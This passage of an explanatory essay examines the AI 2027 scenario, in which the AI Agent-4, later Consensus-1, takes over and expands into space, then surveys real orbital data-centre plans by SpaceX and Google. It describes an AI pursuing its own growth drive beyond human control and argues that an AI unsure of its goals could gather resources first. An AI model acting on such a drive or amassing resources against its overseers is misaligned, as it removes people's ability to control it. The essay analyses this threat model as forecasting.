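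The three trillion tons that Consensus-1 takes by 2035 is about one part in 100 million of Mercury's mass. If Consensus-1 made that into collectors weighing a kilogram per square metre and placed them as far from the Sun as the Earth is, they would catch about one part in 100 million of the Sun's light, and astronomers at other stars wouldn't notice the waste heat. This could change quickly, because the scenario's robot economy could double in about a year without human help. At that pace, it would go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the Sun's whole output in 31 years.

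The scenario is limited evidence about real ASIs. Consensus-1 expands because the scenario gives Agent-4 a drive to grow. With a different drive, the same plot could have ended with a well-ordered Earth and no expansion into space. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story as roughly their most likely single course of events, though their median date for human-level AI is somewhat later than the story's. Even the most likely detailed story can be improbable. If it has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. The scenario also compares guessing a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

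Agent-4's decision to postpone working out what it really wants may be the most useful part for prediction. An AI unsure of its own objectives could reasonably gather resources first and decide later how to use them. It might therefore expand even if all its objectives turned out to be satiable.

### Data centres in orbit

People have started moving computers into space without an ASI prompting them. On 25 November 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million solar-powered data-centre satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. Opponents' concerns included collisions and satellites failing to leave orbit safely at the end of their lives.

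Even with the approval, the constellation, called Starmind, may not exist soon. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, SpaceX must have its first Starmind satellite working by 25 November 2033 or lose the authorisation, and further deadlines run until 2040. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across and generate up to 250 kilowatts.

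Google already has a small prototype in orbit, which Beals (2026) announced on 1 October in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It carries four of the company's AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar panels, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, and two more satellites are due in 2027 to test laser links. Google thinks computing in orbit could become feasible around 2035, but only if launch prices fall from between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram now to roughly $200.

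These projects show that people want computing in space. Their stated reasons are growing demand for AI, the strain data centres put on electricity and water supplies, and the difficulty of getting permission to build on land. These reasons would apply even if AI systems had no objectives of their own, so the projects aren't evidence that an ASI would want to leave the Earth.

An ASI could start expanding much sooner if rockets were cheap and factories were already building satellites by the thousand. An obedient ASI might also expand because its owners told it to. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a February notice, quotes SpaceX describing its proposed constellation of orbital data centres as a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power".

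The constellation's million satellites would generate 250 gigawatts at peak output, about one part in 1.5 million billion of what the Sun emits. Ivliev reports a longer-term vision of factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher that would add up to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. If that rate stayed constant, matching the Sun's output would take about 380 billion years. Owners who wanted the Sun's full power would need machines that build more machines, and an ASI that followed their instructions would have a reason to make them.
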